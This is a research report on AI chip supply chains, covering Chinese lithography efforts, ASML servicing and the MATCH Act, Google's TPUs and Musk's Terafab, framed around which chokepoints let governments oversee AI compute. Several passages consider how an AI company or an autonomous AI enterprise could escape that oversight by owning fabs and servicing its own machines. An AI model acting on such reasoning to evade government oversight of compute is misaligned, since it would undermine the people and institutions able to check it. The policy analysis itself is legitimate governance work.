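Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korea Herald that China announced another DUV machine a few years ago, but that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

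### The EUV prototype and the light source

The Shenzhen prototype was ready for testing in early 2025, and Reuters revealed it that December. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It made EUV light but had not produced working chips, according to two people with knowledge of the project. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats it as only a light source. That may understate its progress, because one of the two people said that a research institute in Changchun had fed the light into the machine's optical system. On the scale above, the prototype is more than a working component but not yet a working machine.

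The prototype's main weakness is its optics. Researchers have struggled to get anything comparable to Zeiss's mirrors. The prototype is also many times larger than ASML's machine, which is the size of a school bus, because the team could not get enough power from a copy of the same size. The project gets other parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

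China needed experienced people as well as money to get this far. People close to the project told Reuters that the reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. From 2019 China offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some recruits in Shenzhen received identity cards in false names. ASML won an $845 million judgment against one former engineer for stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support. A private company that hired the same people could not give them identity cards in false names or protect them from a court in its own country.

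In late September 2026 Richard Yu (余承东), who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV. Huawei posted a summary of his remarks on 6 October, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). Yu did not say that Huawei was building a machine, although Reuters had described the company as coordinating the work. He gave no date or performance figures for the machines.

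The same month, a startup called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The company was founded in 2024 and grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The widely repeated claims that 90% of the device was Chinese-made and that volume production was three to five years away came from staff at the company's stand, whom the Shanghai news service 上观新闻 quoted in *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. The staff were describing the light source, not a whole lithography machine.

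Langdao's website lists a low-power source with an output above 15 watts and more than 100 hours (about four days) of continuous operation. This may not have been the model on display. Langdao also does not state where in the device it measured the output, so any comparison with ASML is rough. If the figures were comparable and speed rose in proportion to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would expose fewer than eight wafers an hour, compared with 125 for ASML's 2018 machine.

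| Chinese result | Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV prototype, Shenzhen | In testing since early 2025 | Between a working component and a working machine | Reuters |
| Light source that Hutcheson assessed | May 2025 | Working component | Hutcheson |
| Aishengna's immersion DUV machine | In production by July 2026 | Working machine, still in need of testing | Potkin |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion DUV machine | On trial at SMIC and Huawei, September 2026 | Working machine, with German lenses | Stanciuc |
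| Langdao's EUV light source | October 2026 | Working component | EconoTimes |

None of these reports describes a factory selling chips it printed on a Chinese immersion or EUV machine. SMIC, which is running DUV trials, is most likely to be the first.

### Forecasts for Chinese EUV

Published dates for Chinese EUV run from 2028 to the late 2030s, and most of the spread comes from people forecasting different things.

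| Forecaster | What would happen | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government (target) | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Reuters |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Reuters |
| Langdao's staff | Volume production of a light source | 2029–2031 | 上观新闻 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | By 2030 | Low and colleagues |
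| ASML's chief executive, in 2024 | China catches up, if it is 10–15 years behind | 2034–2039 | Low and colleagues |
| Korean specialists | A viable machine | Probably not before late 2036 | Jo |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s | Low and colleagues |

Nearly all of these claims are compatible. A prototype might print its first working chips in 2030, and SMIC could still need most of another decade before it could run a fleet of such machines at a profit. ASML's own machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019.

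Forecasters differ on how far ASML's history applies. Low and colleagues use it as their starting point because no other company has built a commercial EUV machine. If the Shenzhen prototype is roughly where ASML was in 2001, commercial chips would follow in 2043 at ASML's pace, or in 2034 at twice that pace. If the prototype is closer to ASML's 2006 machines, they would follow in 2038 at ASML's pace.

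There are good reasons to expect China to be faster than ASML was. Its engineers already know that tin plasma works, which ASML had to find out. China also has former ASML engineers, old ASML parts to study and a government that will pay for failures. But ASML could buy from the best optics and laser firms in the world, while China has to create their equivalents under export controls. The optics seem likely to determine whether it is faster. A light source can be improved in many small steps, but a brighter source does little for a machine whose mirrors blur the pattern, and no Chinese mirror maker is known to have come close to Zeiss.

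Many of the people making public statements also have something to gain. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told the Korea Herald that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity helps them raise money. Ahn suspects that China also wants to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. ASML has reason to reassure investors that Chinese rivals are far behind and to warn politicians that new restrictions would help them catch up, and its executives have done both.

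Low and colleagues put large-scale use of domestic immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. They published this forecast in June 2026, a month before the Aishengna news, but five machines a year is still far from large-scale use. The DUV trials should also improve the EUV forecasts. If SMIC is filling ordinary orders on Chinese DUV machines by 2028, Chinese toolmakers will have shown they can get through the slow stage between a working machine and saleable chips, and an early-2030s date for EUV will look more reasonable.

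### Machines that need their maker

A chipmaker that has bought a lithography machine still needs the company that made it. Parts wear out, and the maker is the only regular source for many of them. Optics and sensors drift, so engineers have to recalibrate them. The maker also writes the software that runs the machine, and its engineers have usually seen a given fault at another fab.

There would be little point in smuggling a complete EUV machine into China. In June 2026, after reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared EUV technology had reached China, ASML said it had never shipped an EUV system there, or any component made specifically for one. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) explains that some in the industry ridiculed the idea because the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, travel in large cargo planes and need extensive installation,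 calibration and service.

China has about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, according to 芯智讯's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. At 20 domestic machines a year, replacing them would take about 17 years, so for now the output of Chinese fabs depends on keeping the existing machines running.

Present rules mostly allow ASML to service its machines in China. The Netherlands has required licences to export some advanced immersion machines since September 2023, and extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, a year later, but it has not banned all servicing. The United States is stricter with its own citizens and residents, who have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China since October 2022. ASML can still send engineers of other nationalities.

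The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close this gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the same month. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines and several other kinds of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban servicing of the immersion machines already there. Servicing would include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on the manufacturing process. American allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States could impose its own controls on their companies. In late November Congress was considering whether to attach the bill to the annual defence act, with votes likely around mid-December.

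The Dutch government is fighting the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the United States is not ASML's boss. He and his colleagues are working with Germany, France and the European Union to keep the bill out of the defence act. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and Bank of America estimated that a full ban on sales and service would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%.

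ASML argues that a ban would backfire. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that other technicians could take over the maintenance, so China would build its own service industry and the West would permanently lose its influence. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up Chinese development of rival machines. ASML is defending its sales, but some evidence supports its argument. In the Shenzhen project, about 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from DUV and EUV machines, with a camera filming each desk and bonuses for those who succeed. People who can rebuild a component can probably learn to repair it.

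Supporters of a ban could answer that China is already trying to build its own machines and will continue whatever Congress decides. They could argue that the threat to withdraw service is therefore most effective now, while Chinese factories have few domestic machines to fall back on. How much a ban would hurt depends on how many spare parts the fabs have stored and how much their technicians have learned, and outsiders can't see either. Production would probably decline gradually, as machines drifted out of alignment and broken parts became harder to replace.

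An AI company with its own fab would be in a similar position. AI processors keep working without their seller's help. Lithography machines need parts and engineers for as long as they run, so a government could put pressure on the company for years after it bought its last machine. The government would need the Netherlands to cooperate, though, and the dispute over the MATCH Act shows that even the United States cannot count on that. To escape this pressure, the company would have to learn to maintain the machines itself and find someone other than ASML to make the parts. These include mirrors and lenses that China, with thousands of engineers working on the problem, still gets from Zeiss or does without.

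## Cloud companies that design their own chips

Google has designed its own AI processors for more than a decade, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have followed. Unlike Huawei, which designs its own because it can't buy better ones, Google can buy almost anything on the market. All five companies leave the manufacturing to others. They need Nvidia less than they did, but they still rely on TSMC's fabs and the same three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

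### Google's TPU

Google began using its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2015. Few people expected a software company to build chips when Google announced the TPU in May 2016, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a history by four Google engineers. The first TPU could only run models that other machines had trained, but it did 30 times as much work per watt as the graphics processors of the time. The second version, in 2017, could also train models, and Google linked 256 of them into one machine. By 2025, a full machine had 9,216 seventh-generation chips, called Ironwood, and 3,600 times the peak speed of the 2017 machine.

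In April 2026 Google introduced the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. In November it announced two more versions, the 8tx and the 8i Max, which it plans to launch in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips*). *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

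Until recently, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google Cloud. Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. By November it had nearly 100 TPU customers, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Anthropic, the largest known customer, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs and added several gigawatts of capacity the following April, according to 刘 (2026) in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？一年连发四款TPU*.

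### Why designers and foundries separated

The first chip companies designed and made their own products, as Intel still does. TSMC, which opened in 1987, offered to make chips for anyone and to sell none of its own. Customers could give it their designs without helping a competitor, and new firms such as Nvidia could enter the business without building a chip factory.

A fab costs almost as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full. Suppose one costs $20 billion, can process 30,000 wafers a month and has five years before newer plants overtake it. If the fab is always full, its owner has to recover about $11,000 of that cost from each wafer. At 8,000 wafers a month, that rises to about $42,000, which is twice what TSMC charges for a finished 3 nm wafer. Epoch AI's estimates imply that AMD, Google and Amazon together used roughly 8,000 wafers a month for their AI chips in 2025,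 counting processes of 5 nm or better.

Foundries keep their fabs full by pooling many customers' orders. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers than Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined use for AI chips. Phone sales and data-centre orders don't necessarily fall at the same time, so a foundry that serves both markets has steadier work than either could provide alone.

High volume also helps a foundry find out which steps are ruining chips, and the Soviet industry suffered from low volume. Because small chips have higher yields, a foundry can sell phone chips while it is still improving a new process and make the larger AI chips once there are fewer defects. A company that made only AI processors in its own fab would have to start with the larger chips, which are harder to make.

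The argument for pooling orders from many customers weakens as AI orders grow, and Google alone may eventually need enough wafers to fill a fab. But if Google ran its own fab, it would still have only its own chips to learn from, while TSMC would learn from making chips for hundreds of customers.

### When a firm makes and when it buys

Economists have a general explanation of where companies draw this line. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that buying costs more than the price, because a firm also has to find a supplier, negotiate with it and enforce the contract. Oliver Williamson later explained that these extra costs are highest when one side has to invest in something that is of little use to anyone else, since the other side can then demand better terms. In simplified form, a firm should make an input itself if

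*c* + *m* < *p* + *t*

where *c* is the firm's own production cost, *m* is the cost of managing the work, *p* is the supplier's price and *t* is the cost of dealing with the supplier, including the risk that it will exploit the firm's dependence.

Google saves more by designing its own chips than it spends developing them. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood chip, while Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, which has about as much memory. If the two chips did equal work and a new TPU cost $1 billion to develop, Google would recover that cost after about 40,000 chips. It received roughly 310,000 Ironwoods in the first quarter of 2026, or more than 40,000 every two weeks. The real saving per chip is smaller, because Nvidia's figure may include some other server parts and Google has to write more of its own software. But Google would still save money if development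 cost several times as much.

Google has little reason to manufacture its own chips. TSMC spreads the cost of its fabs across many customers, so it can sell Google wafers for far less than Google would spend per wafer making a small number itself. TSMC also has less reason to exploit any one customer than a sole supplier of custom equipment would, though its dominance gives it some power over all of them.

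In this calculation, a company that wanted to escape oversight would count a supplier's duty to obey a government as part of *t*, so it might build a fab even at a loss. The economists' account explains why companies seeking profit have stopped at designing chips, but it does not imply that a company with other aims would stop there.

### What Google still buys

Google decides what circuits a TPU needs and how thousands of TPUs work together, and it writes the software that runs on them. Broadcom turns the plan into an exact physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom, whose gross margin on them is probably about 60%. Google could eventually take over more of Broadcom's work. It reports that its AI models and a system called AlphaChip have cut some layout tasks from weeks to hours.

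Both companies also depend on design software from Synopsys and Cadence, which is another possible chokepoint. The United States restricted sales of such software to China for several weeks in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chipmaking processes. Google could not quickly move a finished design to Samsung or Intel, because Broadcom would have to redo much of the layout.

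Google's dependence on memory makers has grown as its chips have improved. The first TPU used ordinary memory, which slowed it down, so Google switched to HBM for the second. A full TPU machine had 4 terabytes of HBM in 2017 and 1,770 terabytes in 2025. Across the four largest American designers, memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The processor dies, the part these companies design, accounted for only 13–14%.

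Packaging is similar. Google used about 81,000 wafers of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, up from 51,000 in 2024. It may be looking for a second source, since Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* mentions a report that Google will use Intel's packaging for its next TPU.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much of the world's supply went into Nvidia's and Google's AI chips. It has no separate figure for Google's share of logic wafers, from which foundries cut the processor dies.

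| Input | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | — |
| Advanced packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | About 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 45.6% | 69.3% | About 8% |

In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes of "owning the full stack" from the TPU to Axion, the general-purpose processor that manages it. He is describing ownership of the designs, and Google buys some parts of those too, because Axion uses technology from the British company Arm. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the new 8tx relies on AMD processors instead of Axion.

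### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Amazon does more of its own chip design than Google does. It bought the chip design company Annapurna Labs, and it pays Marvell and Alchip to help with its Trainium chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, and Epoch AI thinks this low figure is plausible because Amazon's partners earn much less per chip than Broadcom does. By February 2026, Amazon had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, largely for Anthropic, and the next version, Trainium3, was already in use. Doing more of the design saves Amazon money but doesn't give it another place to have the chips made.

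Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide, lists Marvell as Microsoft's partner for its Maia chip and Broadcom as Meta's partner for four planned generations of its MTIA chip.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design processors with Broadcom and start installing them in the second half of 2026. A year later, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs, though 刘 noted in November that the plan had not been officially confirmed. Evidently, a company that has started designing its own chips can still need as many as it can get from others.

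### Who loses leverage

Nvidia has lost leverage over Google. Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. If Nvidia stopped supplying Google, by choice or on a government's orders, Google could keep expanding. Losing that supply would still hurt Google, because Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia chips and will be among the first to offer Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, according to Futurum Group's *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*.

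But Nvidia's share of scarce inputs rose in 2025. According to the research firm TrendForce, Nvidia anticipated the shortages and reserved manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory early, while Google was slower to secure some components (cited in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*). By designing its own chips, Google stopped depending on Nvidia as a supplier and began competing with it for output from TSMC and the memory makers.

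The memory makers are in an even stronger position. All three had effectively sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and the EUV machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A customer that did so would get more memory, but SK hynix would still run the factory and ASML would still supply the machines, so the South Korean and Dutch governments would keep their leverage.

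In-house chips also create new suppliers that a government can instruct. Google can now refuse TPUs to another AI developer or attach conditions to their use. It can't cut off TPUs it has already sold, though, so its move from renting to selling weakens oversight somewhat.

### Controls in the chip and at the foundry

If a government ordered Nvidia to build a location check or a usage meter into its chips, the order would not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That gap would be large, because TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had about a third as much computing power as Nvidia's average quarterly output for the year, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

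A law could instead cover all chip designers. Engineers would then have to develop a mechanism for each kind of chip, and inspectors would have to test each mechanism. The inspectors would need to be independent, because a company that designs chips for its own use has little reason to make the mechanism hard to defeat.

A rule for foundries would cover all these chips, because TSMC makes them all. TSMC knows how many wafers it makes for each order, and a government could forbid it to make AI processors that lack an approved mechanism. American rules already use foundries in a similar way. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that an advanced processor needs an export licence unless a trusted designer or packager can show otherwise. The department acted after TSMC dies were found in Huawei's processors.

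Huawei got those dies through another customer, which shows that a foundry can know who placed an order without knowing who will use the chips. A rule for TSMC would also need Taiwan's cooperation, and it would not cover SMIC or an AI company that owns a fab, such as the planned Terafab.

### When the cloud provider is also a competitor

Customer identity checks would make cloud providers responsible for identifying who is training large AI models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All but Oracle are also prominent AI developers. Google's position is especially awkward because Anthropic is both a major customer for its TPU chips and a competitor.

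A provider could tell from its usage records when a competitor has started a large training run and roughly how big it is. If the provider also had to judge whether the run was suspicious, it could delay the competitor's work by raising doubts about it. Google already puts its own models first when it allocates TPUs. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that "our first priority is making sure we are allocating what we need" to compete in frontier AI.

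A provider's financial interests could also make it too lenient. Parekh reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments are tied to TPUs. A provider that expects a large part of its revenue from one customer has good reason not to report that customer. The OECD finds that companies in this supply chain increasingly own stakes in each other, which gives some providers another reason to want their customers to succeed.

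A government could reduce both problems by setting a fixed reporting threshold, so providers would not have to decide which customers look suspicious. It could also have the reports go to staff separate from the provider's AI developers. But new hardware may limit what those staff can see. The TPU 8tx protects a customer's data and model even while the chip is processing them. This would help keep a competitor's secrets from Google but also hide evidence a regulator might want. Google would still know how many chips the customer used and for how long.

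Neither measure helps with the provider's own models. When Google trains Gemini models on TPUs in its own data centres, no outside cloud company has a record of it. Broadcom and TSMC know how many chips they have delivered, so a regulator could check whether Google was understating its total computing power. The regulator would need reports from Google and inspections to find out what Google was doing with the chips. The same would be true of an autonomous AI enterprise that ran its own data centres but still bought every chip from TSMC.

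## Terafab, a chip factory owned by an AI company

SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, plan to go further than Google and own the factory that makes their chips. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Tesla makes electric cars and is developing humanoid robots. Their joint project, Terafab, is the closest existing case of an AI company trying to own most of its chip supply. By early December 2026, Terafab had a site and a budget for its first phase and was pressing a long list of suppliers to deliver quickly, but it had not yet made a chip.

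### One campus for most of the chain

Musk announced in March that the companies would start with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin, Fortune (2026) reported. This is a research plant equipped to make and test any kind of chip. The main site, which the companies described in August, is in Grimes County, about 70 miles from Houston. The first phase will cost $16.8 billion, and the finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet of factory space, according to *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* (Tom's Hardware).

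Chipmakers normally make processors and memory in separate fabs, and often send both elsewhere for packaging and testing. Terafab would do all of this on one campus. It would also make its own lithography masks, as 吴 (2026) reports in *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单*. The companies hope this will shorten a chip's design cycle, now six to nine months, to a few weeks, because engineers could print a design, test it and correct the mask without waiting for another firm.

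The stated reason for building Terafab is a shortage of chips. According to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026), Terafab's website puts the two companies' combined demand at more than a terawatt of computing, which exceeds the world's current supply. Musk's companies want more chips than anyone will sell them, which is reason enough to make their own, even if they have no wish to avoid oversight.

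Even with Terafab, the companies would depend on other companies in two ways. They expect to use Intel's 14A manufacturing process in the first phase. The US government has owned about 10% of Intel since August 2025, although it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Terafab would make only processors that run finished models, in Tesla's robots and driverless cars and in SpaceX's planned data centres in space. SpaceX would still need other suppliers for the processors it uses to train its Grok models on the ground.

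### The timetable

Musk wants volume production in the second half of 2028, a timeline described as "highly aspirational" in a quote in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Even experienced chipmakers usually need more than three years to build an advanced fab and reach volume production, according to 金融界's *传特斯拉(TSLA.US)与SpaceX(SPCX.US)规划Terafab月产百万片晶圆 可行性遭质疑* (2026). At that pace, counting from the August announcement, Terafab would reach volume production after August 2029. Musk's companies have never manufactured chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Request Price Quotes at Light Speed"... Musk Accelerates In-House AI Chip Production*, although Tesla has designed its own for years.

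Tesla broke ground in April 2026 on the research fab, which is supposed to give the team practice. SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*. On that schedule, engineers could start processing test wafers in about January 2028, six months to a year before the main factory is due to produce in volume.

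Reports conflict on when the first EUV machine will arrive. In October the journalist Tim Culpan reported mid-2027. In December several outlets reported that at least one machine had been delayed from late 2026 to early 2027. 吴 attributes the delay to late delivery by ASML, but 东方财富网's *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备* (2026) attributes it to Terafab falling behind. The second explanation fits the construction schedule better, since the building would not be finished by early 2027.

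Tesla is also preparing for delay. Its next processor, AI5, is for cars and robots, and TSMC and Samsung are due to make it on 2 nm processes. 张 (2026) reports in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* that mass production may not start in 2027, partly because the chip's design partner gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google. If Terafab is late too, Tesla may turn to Intel's factories. Tesla therefore has a strong commercial reason to want its own fab, but it expects to rely on other companies' fabs for at least two more generations of chips, since AI5's successor, AI6, is also planned for TSMC and Samsung.

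### A hundred machines and a million wafers

Since November, much larger figures have circulated for Terafab, which may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030 and has a target of processing a million wafers a month by about 2032.

The first figure comes from The Information, which reported that Terafab had told ASML it might need 100 machines. The often-repeated value of $40 billion assumes a price of about $400 million each, which is close to the price of ASML's newest type. At the roughly $250 million that a standard EUV machine costs, the total would be $25 billion. The second figure comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which reported that Terafab had given it to equipment suppliers. Later reports give different dates. 吴 has "by 2032" and 金融界 has "from 2032", while Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* credits a different outlet, Financial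 News, and describes the message to suppliers as informal.

Neither figure represents an order. A customer that wants suppliers to expand has good reason to give high estimates of its future needs, and according to 张, ASML has hardly included this demand in its own forecasts. But one can at least check whether the two figures are consistent.

Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus to reportedly install 10 EUV chipmaking tools at its fab* estimates that five EUV machines could support 17,000 to 20,000 wafers a month if each wafer needed 20 EUV layers. That is 3,400 to 4,000 wafers per machine, about half of what a machine could do running nonstop. Terafab plans to make a million wafers a month, including about 300,000 for processors, which would need 75 to 88 machines at that rate. The other 700,000 are for memory, which needs fewer EUV layers. Assuming five layers each, they would need another 44 to 51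 machines, for a total of roughly 120 to 140. So 100 machines in 2030 would be a plausible step towards a million wafers a month two or more years later.

The same estimates make the terawatt target look less plausible. About 65 large processor dies fit on a wafer, and in a modern AI server each die accounts for roughly a kilowatt of power, including memory and networking. If the factory made 300,000 wafers a month, all carrying such dies and with no defects, a year's output would draw about 234 gigawatts, less than a quarter of a terawatt. A factory of that size would be far larger than any in existence. A terawatt is also about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States, which helps explain Musk's interest in putting the chips in orbit.

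The table compares the plans with existing or planned capacity elsewhere. The last column is Terafab's reported ambition divided by the figure beside it.

| Measure | Terafab's ambition | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wafers a month | 1 million | TSMC's total capacity in 2024: about 1.4 million | 0.7 |
| All wafers a month | 1 million | Planned capacity of Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker: 25,000 | 40 |
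| Memory wafers a month | 700,000 | Samsung's ordinary memory capacity: 650,000–700,000 | 1.0–1.1 |
| EUV machines | 100 by 2030 | ASML's sales in 2025: just under 50 | About 2 |

TSMC took almost four decades to reach its present size, and its total includes many older, simpler chips. The comparison with ASML is less discouraging, because if the 100 machines arrived evenly from 2027 to 2030, Terafab would take 25 a year, about half the number ASML sold in 2025. ASML once aimed to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. But demand is likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and some buyers are keen to place orders for 2030, as Shilov (2026) notes in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. To supply Terafab, ASML would have to put a newcomer that might cancel its order ahead of established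 customers.

The announced money is also far too small for the larger plan. If a fab that makes 30,000 advanced wafers a month costs $20 billion, the first phase's budget would pay for a capacity of about 25,000 a month, even with nothing spent on memory or packaging. At full scale, processor capacity alone would cost about $200 billion. TrendForce cited earlier Reuters figures of $55 billion at first and up to $119 billion for the completed project. Terafab's website gives no total, only a statement that later expansion could make the investment much higher. It also lists 3,000 expected jobs. That could be enough for a first phase, but hardly for a factory approaching the size of TSMC, which employs more than 80,000 people.

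### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX gave a more cautious account for its share sale in June 2026. Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose the main risks and can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX has no long-term contracts for chips and expects to keep buying them from outside suppliers, and its partners in Terafab are free to leave.

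In the filing, SpaceX also warns that its orbital computing plans need far more chips than it can currently get, and that relying on outside chipmakers exposes it to "fab capacity shortages, raw material constraints, geopolitical disruptions, and natural disasters", as quoted in a Tom's Hardware article reposted by Blizine. Lawyers fill the risk sections of filings with anything that might go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence that Terafab will fail. The lack of long-term contracts is more informative because it describes SpaceX's actual position, and it means the company could lose its supply of chips long before it had a replacement.

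SpaceX's spending also suggests that it expects to buy chips for years. In its earnings call of 4 August, SpaceX (2026) reported spending $15.8 billion on AI computing in one quarter, almost as much as the cost of Terafab's entire first phase. Musk told analysts on the same call that the company had decided to build "exclusively on NVIDIA". Two days later, he and his colleagues unveiled the Grimes County site. These plans are compatible if Terafab supplies cars, robots and satellites while Nvidia supplies the data centres. But a government could still use Nvidia to limit SpaceX's ability to train AI models, unless Terafab also started making training chips.

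### What Terafab would still have to buy

Terafab has asked Samsung and three of the largest makers of chip equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, for prices and delivery times, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *Musk is asking chip suppliers to move at ‘light speed’* (2026). It has also approached South Korean suppliers in nearly every part of the supply chain (Tsai, 2026, *Elon Musk expands South Korean supplier network for Terafab*). Its buyers asked some Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months. One called the deadline exceptionally demanding but said it would try. Others doubt that the schedule or the demand will hold (Hsiao, 2026, *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*).

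If the factory worked exactly as planned, its owners would still need most of what appears below.

| Input | Likely source | Government with power over the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, parts and servicing | ASML | Netherlands |
| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| The 14A process | Intel | United States |
| Photoresist, gases and other chemicals | Japanese and South Korean firms | Japan; South Korea |
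| Piping and testing components | South Korean firms | South Korea |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Processors for ground data centres | Nvidia, made by TSMC | United States; Taiwan |

The list is long because Terafab would combine the stages that turn a blank wafer into a tested chip but would still rely on outside industries to supply them. Terafab would deal directly with equipment and chemical makers that TSMC now deals with on its customers' behalf. The governments in the last column, including a few that SpaceX has little to do with today, could therefore see more of SpaceX's dependence.

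Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean toolmaker, announced in June that it would invest 50 billion won in SpaceX, hoping to sell equipment to Terafab. The small stake would give Hanmi a reason to keep supplying the factory, but it would not stop the South Korean government from blocking the sales.

In October, TSMC confirmed that it was discussing cooperation with Terafab but would not negotiate over its control of any fab (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). A deal on those terms would give Musk's companies experienced engineers and probably save them years. It would also put production under the control of an outside company that regulators already know how to deal with.

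### Data centres, power and orbit

SpaceX already owns more of the later stages of the supply chain than most AI developers do. At the end of June 2026 it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year before. It expected to have more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Musk's rough estimate for the end of 2027 was closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. According to Epoch AI, its largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, was the largest operating AI data centre in the world in September, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. SpaceX also rents out capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 to customers including Google and Anthropic. Like Google, it can see how much of its capacity rivals use, while no outside provider can see how much it uses itself.

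The company has also supplied part of its own electricity with gas turbines and Tesla batteries. This makes it less dependent on the local utility, but the turbines need fuel deliveries and pollution permits. xAI ran turbines at the first Colossus site to avoid waiting for a full grid connection. In July 2025, after protests about the turbines already running there, the county health department, which regulates local air quality, granted xAI a permit for 15 of them.

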